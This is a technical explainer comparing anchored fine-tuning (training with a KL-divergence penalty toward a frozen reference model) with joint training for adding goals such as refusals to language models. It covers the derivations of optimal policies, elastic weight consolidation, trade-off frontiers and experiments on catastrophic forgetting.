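# Adding a goal to a trained model: anchored fine-tuning compared with joint training

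## The two recipes and what a fair comparison requires

Anchored fine-tuning and joint training are two ways of adding a goal to a language model. In anchored fine-tuning, the developer first trains the model on general text, keeps a frozen copy, and then trains the model on the new goal while penalizing drift from the copy. In joint training, the developer trains the model on general text and the new goal together in the original run. The choice matters because training on something new often damages a model's existing abilities, and the two recipes guard against that damage in different ways.

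Suppose a model can continue a news story, translate French and write Python. It will also answer a request for bomb-making instructions, because it has only learned to continue text plausibly. The developer wants it to refuse such requests without getting worse at anything else. With the anchored recipe, the developer pairs dangerous requests with refusals and trains the finished model on these pairs, using a frozen copy of the original to check how far its answers move. With the joint recipe, the developer puts the refusals in the pretraining text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary web pages together with short conversations in which a dangerous request is followed by a refusal. An automatic pipeline had produced these conversations by rewriting the most harmful documents in the corpus.

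### Policies, rewards and drift

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss but trains the model on prompts paired with responses that somebody wants it to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own response, a reward function scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used both methods for InstructGPT. Labelers wrote demonstrations for the SFT stage and then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. A second model learned from the rankings to predict which output a labeler would prefer,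 and its predictions served as the reward.

In RL, a language model is called a policy, π. Given a prompt x, it produces a response y with probability π(y | x). The frozen copy is the reference policy, π_ref. According to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), this is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Anchoring to this copy holds the model to its state after SFT, including any damage SFT has done.

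The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and its value depends on their order. Take a borderline request that the reference policy refuses half the time and the newly trained policy refuses 99 times in 100. With natural logarithms,

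KL(new ‖ ref) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

KL(ref ‖ new) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(ref ‖ new) is larger because the new policy has almost stopped giving an answer that the reference gave half the time. As the new policy's refusal rate approaches 100%, KL(ref ‖ new) grows without limit, while KL(new ‖ ref) never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. If instead the reference refuses 99 times in 100 and the new policy refuses half the time, the two values swap. KL(new ‖ ref) is high when the new policy often gives answers that the reference hardly ever gave.

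RL fine-tuning usually penalizes KL(new ‖ ref), or reverse KL. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual way to estimate it. The program samples a response from the model being trained, adds up the log-probabilities that this model and the frozen reference copy each assign to its tokens, and subtracts the reference copy's total from the trained model's. Averaging this difference over many samples gives an estimate of the divergence.

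### The two losses

Write θ for the model's weights, L_old for the original prediction loss and L_new for the loss on the new goal (for an RL goal, minus the expected reward). The recipes are then:

Anchored: minimize L_new(θ) + β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), starting from the reference model.

Joint: minimize L_old(θ) + w · L_new(θ), starting from random weights.

The anchored loss uses the frozen copy in place of the old data, and only on the prompts where the training program computes the penalty. Joint training has no earlier model to copy, but the old data keeps shaping the weights until the last step. Raising β favors the old behavior, and raising w favors the new goal. At β = 0, the anchored recipe is plain fine-tuning. Some anchors replace the KL term with a distance between weights or internal features, but they serve the same purpose.

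### Recipes in between

Most real training falls between these two recipes. Replay, for example, mixes old training data into the later stage. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) write the total loss as L_new + λ · L_replay and try both next-token loss and KL(ref ‖ new) on old text as the replay term. When the old text is unavailable, the frozen model can generate a substitute, which makes the two terms nearly equivalent. KL(ref ‖ new) is the average of log p_ref − log p_θ over text from the frozen model. Since log p_ref does not depend on the weights being trained, lowering this divergence is, on average, the same as lowering next-token loss on the generated text. This kind of anchor is therefore also joint training on a synthetic version of the old data. The equivalence does not hold for KL(new ‖ ref), the direction that RL usually penalizes.

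Developers also combine sources of replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuning mixture that includes some of the base model's original post-training data and text that the unmodified base model generated. Ouyang and colleagues used a single objective: reward, minus β times the drift from the SFT model, plus γ times the log-probability of pretraining text. They added the pretraining term because RL with the KL penalty alone had lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

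Midtraining introduces the new goal late in training, while general text is still part of the mixture. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialized data blended into general data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on 50 billion. For one variant, they added documents about well-behaved AI systems only during midtraining.

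Joint post-training combines two goals after pretraining. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) minimize λ · L_DPO + (1 − λ) · L_SFT. DPO, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and its loss already contains the reference policy. The sum doesn't include the pretraining loss, so "joint" has a narrower meaning here than in the strict recipe.

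Early exposure means including some of the fine-tuning data in pretraining, then fine-tuning as usual. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) does this with music and instruction data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) does it with chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs, with the specialist text repeated many times and making up a few percent of the pretraining tokens. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) inserts short safety verdicts between passages of text in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

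The strict joint recipe, with the goal in the loss from the first step and no later stage, is rarer. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. One of its variants uses a weighted sum of two terms, one that raises the probability of acceptable sentences and one, with weight α, that lowers the probability of the tokens in bad ones.

### Three meanings of "preserved"

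Say the refusals now work. Whether the developer has preserved the model depends on when and how somebody checks.

The simplest check is to test the old abilities right after adding the goal. Researchers in continual learning, who study models that learn tasks in sequence, define forgetting this way. *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* (2026) measures it as the model's best accuracy so far on an earlier task minus its current accuracy, averaged over earlier tasks. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) points out that leaving the model unchanged minimizes forgetting, so a model that learns nothing gets a perfect score. The definition also fits joint training badly because a jointly trained model has no earlier state to compare against. The experimenter has to train an otherwise identical model on the old data alone and compare the two.

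A more useful check compares old abilities among models that do equally well on the new goal. For example, it could compare how well models write Python when they all refuse 95% of dangerous requests. *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* addresses the do-nothing problem by adding a measure called intransigence, which is how far the model's accuracy on the new task falls short of that of a model trained jointly on all the data. This measure is reasonable in continual learning but awkward here, because joint training is one of the methods being compared.

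A fair comparison should also cover later fine-tuning. A customer may fine-tune the model on legal contracts, and the developer would like it to keep both its Python ability and its refusals. Feng and colleagues measure loss on the target data right after post-training and again after further fine-tuning on other data. Models with nearly equal losses at the first measurement had diverged by the second.

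### Trade-off frontiers

Each recipe produces a family of models, one for every choice of β or w, learning rate (the size of each update step) and training length. Each model can be plotted as a point, with success on the new goal on one axis and old abilities on the other. A model is on the trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier, if every model in the family that beats it on one axis does worse on the other. A fair comparison is between the two recipes' frontiers.

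Comparing one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) from each recipe may reveal very little about which recipe is better. For example, an anchored model might refuse 95% of dangerous requests and score 60 on the old tests, while a joint model refuses 90% and scores 64. A larger β might have lowered the anchored model's refusal rate to 90%, matching the joint model, and raised its old-test score to 66, which would beat the joint model's score, or only to 61, which would still be lower.

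The effect is large in practice. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on tool use with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per update). The gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use and 9.27 points higher on a suite of old abilities. Anyone who picks checkpoints by new-task score alone would choose the harsher setting and conclude that SFT causes catastrophic forgetting. Joshi and colleagues suggest picking checkpoints by the sum of the new-task gain and the change in old abilities, or by the largest gain within a fixed limit on forgetting. The sum gives a point on a refusal test the same weight as a point on a Python test, which few developers would accept. The limit at least requires developers to decide how much forgetting they will accept.

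An experimenter also can't skip the sweep by giving both recipes the same weight, because β and w multiply different quantities. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) also warn in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that doubling the weight on an objective need not double the result, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear.

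### What a fair test holds fixed

Both recipes should get the same amount of the same new-goal data. In the comparison by Korbak and colleagues, the joint arm had feedback throughout 3.3 billion tokens of training, while the fine-tuned arms had it only for the last 1.66 billion or 300 million. The joint arm therefore had feedback on more tokens as well as earlier. Feng and colleagues avoid this in one experiment by dividing a single pass over the target data between pretraining and post-training in varying proportions.

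Total compute and tuning effort should also match, though tuning effort is harder to equalize. Testing another value of β requires only one more fine-tuning run, while testing another value of w requires one more pretraining run, and each of the runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. A laboratory is therefore likely to tune the anchored arm more finely than the joint arm. If it wants to promote pretraining, however, it may neglect the fine-tuning baseline instead. Baek and colleagues searched over learning rates for every model and stopped fine-tuning when loss on held-out domain text stopped falling, but they chose the winning runs by domain loss, a practice that Joshi and colleagues criticize.

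Finally, the post-hoc arm needs an anchor, which many experiments leave out. Plain SFT has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and even RL may lack one. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, drops the KL term on the grounds that such models can move far from their starting point and the restriction is unnecessary.

| Study | Arm with early or joint training | Arm without it | Later stage |
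|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Feedback throughout pretraining | Plain pretraining, then feedback for the last 50% or 10% of tokens | Supervised, no anchor |
| Baek and colleagues | Domain text in pretraining and in fine-tuning | Domain text in fine-tuning only | No anchor; replay in a separate test |
| Feng and colleagues | Target data in both stages; in one test, all of it in pretraining | Target data in post-training only | No anchor; replay in a separate test |
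| Sam and colleagues | Safety interventions in pretraining, then safety tuning | Safe-only pretraining, then the same safety tuning | Supervised |
| Tice and colleagues | Alignment documents in pretraining, then SFT and DPO | The same SFT and DPO alone | DPO includes a reference policy |
| Li and colleagues | Safety verdicts in both stages | Ordinary pretraining and safety tuning, no verdicts | Supervised |
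| Fernando and colleagues | DPO and SFT losses mixed after pretraining | DPO, then SFT | SFT without an anchor |

The most common design compares early data plus post-training with post-training alone. Developers post-train their chat models anyway, so they want to know whether early data adds anything. An experimenter can test this by holding post-training constant and varying the pretraining corpus. A positive result shows that early data helps a model that is also post-trained. It doesn't show whether early data alone would beat post-training alone, or whether a well-tuned anchor would have closed the gap.

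The anchors are missing for a simpler reason. Supervised fine-tuning is stable and takes little compute, and its standard loss has no reference policy. RL with a KL penalty is harder to get working, especially on small models. Korbak and colleagues tried it on their 124-million-parameter models but left out the runs because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

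## What each recipe would produce with perfect optimization

Training rarely reaches the exact minimum of its loss, but working out that minimum is useful because it separates two reasons the recipes might differ. They may have different optimal policies, or they may have the same one but approach it differently during training.

We assume that the model can represent any distribution over responses, that data is unlimited, and that the reference policy matches the data distribution p exactly after pretraining. For a single prompt, q(y) is the new policy's probability of response y, and r(y) is the reward for that response.

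### The anchored optimum

The anchored recipe maximizes

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

while keeping the probabilities summed to 1. If q(y) rises slightly for one response, the objective changes at the rate r(y) − β(log(q(y)/p(y)) + 1). At the optimum this rate is the same for every response, since otherwise shifting some probability from one response to another would still help. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for q gives

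q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through this derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. A shorter proof, in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), rewrites the objective as β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*), with q* standing for the formula above. The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = q*, so q* is the unique best policy. Any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its divergence from q*.

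The formula multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their old odds relative to each other. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by exp(1/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A response that the reference model never gives still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

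### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the new policy is the posterior. If the reward is the log-probability that a response is inoffensive and β = 1, the optimum is the old model's distribution conditioned on being inoffensive. In the limiting case where the evidence rules out some responses entirely, a developer could get the optimal distribution by sampling from the old model and discarding the forbidden outputs.

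Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or shares it among several that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and stress that a perfect reward would not prevent it. They want to avoid it even when one response is best. Users can measure the uncertainty of a model that keeps a full distribution, and the single most probable text is often of poor quality.

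That argument is open to dispute. If the reward captures everything the developer cares about, the best policy should give the best response every time. A developer doesn't want a model to give occasional faulty proofs just because they were common on the web. A developer who wants ten different drafts can reward each draft for differing from the earlier ones, which is more direct than staying close to web text. On this view, the penalty is a practical device that keeps the model exploring and stops the policy from changing too fast for the reward model to remain accurate.

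The reply is that rewards for hard tasks may never be that good, in which case staying close to existing data limits the damage from a wrong reward. And if the model is supposed to predict the world, the developer wants a conditioned version of its old distribution anyway. When the aim is to preserve old behavior, the objection matters mostly on prompts with one right answer. A request for a short story has no single best response to converge on, and the variety of the model's old responses is part of what the developer is trying to keep.

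Another doubt concerns agents that query a search engine or talk to a person, whose results depend on more than their own text. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same equivalence for whole trajectories, with the probability of each trajectory multiplied by exp(r/β). An agent can match that distribution exactly only if it controls everything random in the trajectory. It can choose better search queries, but it can't make a given query more likely to return a useful result.

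Korbak, Perez and Buckley also concede that the theory gives limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters and has yet to explain why, in earlier experiments with human feedback, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the drift throughout training. The formula does imply this for small drifts, where the gain in reward is about σ · √(2 · KL) and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. It doesn't explain why the pattern should continue once the drift is large. The penalty also doesn't have to be explicit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which adopts the Bayesian reading, notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the drift reaches a chosen limit.

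### The joint optimum

The joint recipe minimizes the prediction loss minus w times the expected reward:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) − w Σ q(y) r(y).

Raising q(y) slightly lowers this loss at the rate p(y)/q(y) + w·r(y). As before, the rate is the same for every response at the optimum. Calling the common value η gives

q(y) = p(y) / (η − w·r(y)).

Multiplying the condition by q(y) and summing over responses gives η = 1 + w · (the new policy's expected reward). A program usually has to find η numerically, and *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) uses Newton's method. The formula with a fraction appears in game-playing research. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) presents it alongside the exponential formula and shows that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, approximately follows the one with a fraction when it divides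 its search among possible moves.

Penalizing KL(ref ‖ new) amounts to training on old text, as replay does, so an anchored recipe with that penalty would also produce the joint optimum. Some RL fine-tuning uses this penalty in effect. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) analyzes Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models. GRPO's penalty is designed to estimate KL(new ‖ ref), but at the point where training settles, its gradient matches that of KL(ref ‖ new), and the resulting policy has the joint form. In this idealized setting, the two recipes differ only in the direction of the KL divergence.

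### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a prompt asks for bomb-making instructions. The old model gives them 90% of the time (reward 0), refuses curtly 9% of the time (reward 1), and refuses while offering safe help 1% of the time (reward 2). The anchored recipe uses β = 0.5. The joint recipe uses w ≈ 0.83, chosen to give the same expected reward.

| | Old model | Anchored | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
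| Gives the instructions (reward 0) | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Refuses curtly (reward 1) | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Refuses and offers safe help (reward 2) | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Expected reward | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| KL(new ‖ ref) | 0 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| KL(ref ‖ new) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The joint policy makes the best response 36 times as probable as before and hardly changes the probability of the curt refusal, while the anchored policy makes both refusals more probable. At equal reward, the joint policy also gives the dangerous instructions more often, 53% of the time compared with 43% for the anchored policy.

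For a given expected reward, the anchored optimum has the lowest possible KL(new ‖ ref), and the joint optimum has the lowest possible KL(ref ‖ new), which is the rise in prediction loss on the old data. If preservation is measured by that loss, the ideal joint policy will therefore do at least as well as the ideal anchored one. Sampling from the new model and counting responses that the old model would hardly ever give is closer to measuring KL(new ‖ ref), which favors the anchored policy.

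The anchored recipe would produce the joint policy if it were given a different reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the fact that a reward built from log(target/reference) makes the anchored optimum equal the target, and applies it to a simple mixture of two bell curves. In the bomb example, the anchored recipe would need rewards of 0, 0.34 and 2.06 instead of 0, 1 and 2, so the joint loss in effect gives the curt refusal about a third of its stated reward.

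The recipes also affect the old model's other responses differently when the new goal is weighted heavily. If rewards run from 0 to R, the joint formula leaves every old response with at least 1/(1 + wR) of its original probability, while the anchored formula can shrink a response's probability exponentially. In the example, lowering β to 0.1 puts 99.96% of the probability on the best response and gives the instructions a probability of about 2 in 10 million. With w = 10, the joint policy still gives the instructions 4.5% of the time. This minimum helps when the reward overlooks good old responses, but a developer trying to remove a dangerous behavior would have to raise w much further.

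Penalizing drift from the reference model doesn't guarantee varied outputs. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that if the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β, nearly all the probability goes to one strategy, which they describe as a group of reasoning traces that training strengthens or weakens together. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. The KL term only counteracts that pressure, and it has to be tuned to be strong enough. *ARMOR* (2026) adds that a policy can concentrate on a few of the reference model's most likely responses while KL(new ‖ ref) stays low.

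### When the two optima agree

Many new goals have only two reward levels. For example, a program passes or fails its tests, and a model refuses or complies. For such goals, both formulas produce the same set of policies on a single prompt. Each formula multiplies the probabilities of all passing responses by one number and those of all failing responses by another, so an anchored policy and a joint policy with the same total probability of passing are identical.

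They do reach a given pass rate at very different settings. If passing earns 1 and failing 0, and the old model passes with probability p, the joint policy passes with probability

½ · ( 1 − 1/w + √( (1 − 1/w)² + 4p/w ) ).

For w above 1, this is at least 1 − 1/w for any p above zero, however small. If the old model passed one time in a million, w = 2 raises the pass rate to one half. The anchored recipe raises it to only about 7 in a million at β = 0.5, and needs β ≈ 0.07 to reach one half. Vojnovic and Yun derive the same expression for GRPO when it compares responses in pairs, with β in place of 1/w. At β = 0.04, a default in a widely used software library, the better of two answers should end up with a probability of at least 96%. They conclude that at such settings the reward may largely determine the outcome, and the reference policy may have very little effect.

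The two recipes no longer agree when there are many prompts, because a single value of β or w applies to all of them. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the old model refuses the first half the time and the second 1% of the time. Anchored training at β = 0.5 raises the refusal rates to 88% and 7%. A joint policy with the same average refusal rate refuses 74% and 21% of the time. The anchored recipe multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor on every prompt, while the joint recipe multiplies them by more where refusals were rare. A developer worried about requests the old model almost always answered would prefer the joint result.

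The differences also fade when training changes the model only slightly. For small w and large β, both formulas reduce to

q(y) ≈ p(y) · (1 + w · (r(y) − average reward)), with w = 1/β.

An idealized comparison can therefore show a difference between the recipes only when the new goal moves the policy a long way and either has several reward levels or covers prompts with different starting points.

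### Anchoring the weights

So far we have treated the policy as a list of probabilities that can be set freely. Training changes a model's weights instead, and some anchors act on the weights directly. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Its derivation starts from joint training and replaces the loss on the old data with a substitute that can be computed while that data is still available.

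Call the old data A and the new data B. By Bayes' rule,

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

Finding the weights that make the left side largest amounts to training on both datasets jointly. On the right, log p(B | θ) is minus the new loss, and everything that A has to contribute sits in log p(θ | A). Computing that term everywhere would require the old data, but its shape near the old solution θ_A is easier to describe. Training on A has already found a minimum there, so the slope is zero, and the simplest approximation is a bowl:

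−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A) + constant.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how steeply the old loss rises in each direction. Statisticians call this step a Laplace approximation. H has one entry for every pair of weights, far too many for a large network, so EWC keeps only the diagonal. It estimates those entries with the Fisher information F, which a program can calculate from ordinary gradients. The training loss becomes

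L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)².

The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, more strongly where the old task is sensitive to that weight. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, notes that λ replaces the number of old examples, which appears in the derivation. He describes the penalty as an approximation of the old loss that is accurate near θ_A, so minimizing the sum of the new loss and the penalty approximates training on both tasks at once.

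A model with two weights, x and y, shows how much the stiffness matters. Let the old loss be (10x² + 0.1y²)/2 and the new loss ((x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)/2. The old loss is lowest when both weights are 0, but it changes little with y. The new loss is lowest when both are 1. Joint training that weights the two losses equally solves 10x + (x − 1) = 0 and 0.1y + (y − 1) = 0, which gives x ≈ 0.09 and y ≈ 0.91. Most of the learning therefore takes place in y, where it barely raises the old loss.

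A uniform anchor is equally stiff for both weights, so fine-tuning moves them equally. To reach the same new loss as joint training, it moves both to about 0.35, and the shift in x raises the old loss a lot.

| Training | x | y | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, equal weights | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| Uniform anchor | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.633 | 0.417 |
| Anchor with the true curvature | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 0.417 |

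The anchor with the true curvature matches joint training exactly because the old loss here is quadratic. The uniform anchor does more than seven times as much damage for the same gain. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this pattern in networks that classified scrambled images of digits, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) also found that sensitivity-based anchors clearly beat uniform ones.

EWC can do as badly as the uniform anchor because it keeps only the diagonal of H. If the example is rotated by 45 degrees, the steep direction becomes a mixture of the two weights. Both diagonal entries of H are then 5.05, and only the off-diagonal entries, which EWC discards, distinguish the steep direction from the shallow one. EWC therefore anchors both weights equally strongly, just as the uniform anchor does.

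In *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that a quadratic penalty with the full Hessian can replace the old data in linear regression, because it reproduces the old loss exactly. In logistic regression the match is only approximate, because the curvature changes as the weights move. On a version of the ImageNet image-recognition dataset split into successive tasks, their method reached 74% accuracy with a memory equal to 2% of the data, compared with 77.6% for training on all the data together.

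For adding a third goal, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested keeping two penalties, one pulling the weights toward those learned on A and another pulling them toward those learned after B. Huszár shows that this counts A twice, because training on B already held the weights near A's solution. A single penalty centered on the latest weights, with the strengths for A and B added together, avoids the error. In continual linear regression, *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) finds that the best penalty gives more weight to tasks with more examples.

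Anchors on outputs and anchors on weights are closely related. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately ½ ΔᵀFΔ in either direction, where F is now the full Fisher matrix averaged over the same prompts. Near the old weights, a KL penalty therefore behaves like EWC with the off-diagonal entries included. Further away, the KL penalty still depends on the model's actual outputs, while EWC's penalty remains a quadratic fitted around the old weights.

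### Anchoring as a problem with two objectives

Both recipes add together two conflicting quantities. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang et al., 2021) treats staying close to an existing policy as a separate objective alongside the task reward.

A weighted sum can't always reach every point on the trade-off frontier. Suppose the achievable models are one that scores 10 on old abilities and 0 on refusals, one that scores 0 and 10, and one that scores 4 on both. Neither of the first two beats the third on both measures. But for any weights, one of the first two has a weighted average of at least 5, while the third always has 4, so maximizing the weighted sum never selects the third. Switching at random between the first two would average 5 on each measure, but few developers would ship a model that lacks its old abilities on half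 its calls. Abdolmaleki and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a small test function whose frontier curves inward, where the weighted sum found only the two ends.

Their alternative computes an improved policy for each objective separately, then trains one policy to imitate a weighted mixture of them. It found solutions along the whole test frontier. For learning from a fixed dataset, the method becomes an RL loss plus a term that raises the probability of the recorded actions. This is similar to the objective Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, which combined reward with a term for pretraining text. On nine simulated control tasks, the versions trained to handle a range of trade-offs at once mostly scored higher than the weighted sum, but the methods scored about the same on a second benchmark. The best trade-off setting varied by task.

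If the model can assign any probabilities, this difficulty can't arise. Expected reward is linear in q and both KL divergences are convex, so the frontier has no inward curve and each point on it can be reached with some value of β or w. The gaps come from limits on what the network can represent. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studied linear networks in which several tasks share one layer. When the shared layer is too narrow to serve every task perfectly, optimizing a weighted sum may be unable to reach the balanced solutions. When it's wide enough, a single network is optimal for every task, and optimizing with any task weights will produce it.

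This gives neither recipe an advantage, because both use weighted sums. A developer can reach points like the balanced model above by instead setting a limit on the damage to old abilities and maximizing the new goal within it. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) turns the EWC penalty into a constraint.

### What perfect optimization leaves out

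The formulas for q treat every prompt separately. In a real network, the same weights produce both the refusals and the Python, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others, including prompts that the penalty doesn't cover. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that a language model may be unable to represent the ideal posterior. Two recipes with the same ideal policy could then produce different compromises.

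No reference policy has learned p exactly from finite data, and the anchored formula preserves its errors. If the reference makes a good response ten times too rare compared with another, that factor of ten remains after training. Joint training keeps fitting the real data, so it can correct such errors, though it can also overfit when the data is scarce. The Laplace approximation, as Huszár notes, becomes exact only in the limit of infinite data. The formulas can make a one-in-a-million response common, but in practice RL can't reward a response it never samples.

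The formulas also leave out the order of learning, since a perfect optimizer reaches the same solution wherever it starts. Real networks have many solutions to the same task, and which one training finds depends on where it starts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect a large network to have a good solution for the new task close to the old weights, which is why a weight anchor can work. If the only solutions that work for both tasks are far from those weights, joint training from random weights may find one, while an anchored model would have to cross a region that the anchor penalizes.

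## What a penalty for drift protects and what it costs

A KL penalty is an average over prompts that somebody has to choose, and RL fine-tuning normally uses the ones it is already training on. In the refusal example, the program would compare the new model with the frozen copy only on requests for bomb-making instructions, where the developer wants the answers to change, and not on requests for Python, where the developer wants them to stay the same. If the Python answers do stay the same, it is because the two kinds of answer share weights, so limiting change in one partly limits change in the other.

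The experiments suggest that an anchor protects behavior on the inputs where the program computes it and on similar inputs, but that the protection fades on dissimilar ones.

### Anchors on the new task's inputs

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach an image classifier new categories when its original training images were no longer available. Their method first runs the original network on every new image and stores the probabilities it gives to the old categories. Training then minimizes

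L_new + λ · H(stored probabilities, current probabilities),

where H is the cross-entropy. The method softens both sets of probabilities by taking square roots and rescaling, so that a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1 and unlikely categories count for more. Cross-entropy differs from KL(ref ‖ new) only by a constant, so this is an output anchor on the new task's images. A network that is learning to tell bird species apart has to keep giving each bird photograph the same scores for the 1,000 old categories.

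Li and Hoiem compared this anchor with plain fine-tuning and with joint training on old and new images. Their joint arm started from the pretrained network, so it resembles full replay more than the strict joint recipe. With AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that scored about 57% on ImageNet, the three methods lost the following numbers of percentage points on ImageNet:

| New task | Fine-tuning | Anchor on new images | Joint training |
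|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (PASCAL VOC) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

When the new images showed everyday objects or birds, the anchor prevented more than half of the damage from fine-tuning, even though training used no old images. With handwritten digits, it prevented little more than a quarter. A picture of a 7 contains almost nothing that the old categories depend on, so the network's outputs for dogs and trucks can still change even if its outputs for digits are kept stable. Joint training kept nearly all the old accuracy with digits, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks.

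The gap also widened when Li and Hoiem repeated the bird experiment with the larger VGG network. Anchored fine-tuning lost 8.2 points of ImageNet accuracy, compared with 0.2 for joint training. They also describe a nearly identical method, A-LTM, whose developers concluded that keeping the old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks, because A-LTM's developers started from small datasets and added large ones, while they did the reverse.

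Learning without Forgetting also tested an anchor on the weights, adding (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss, where w₀ is the original weights. The results fell between plain fine-tuning and freezing the shared weights, and the output anchor did better. The paper attributes this to the way many small changes in weights can add up to a large change in outputs. This penalty treats all weights equally, so the result isn't evidence against elastic weight consolidation or other sensitivity-based anchors. Cutting the learning rate on the shared weights to a tenth also failed to prevent the forgetting, and it lowered accuracy on the new task.

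### InstructGPT and the larger penalty

OpenAI ran into the same problem with InstructGPT, and added pretraining text to the objective after RL had lowered the model's benchmark scores. Written out, this objective, which Ouyang and colleagues call PPO-ptx after the RL algorithm they used (proximal policy optimization), maximizes

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ].

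The first average is over customers' prompts x and the current model's responses y, and the second is over passages z of pretraining text. The drift penalty therefore applies to the kind of request customers sent, while the γ term applies to general text. Ouyang and colleagues included the drift penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, and the γ term to preserve old abilities.

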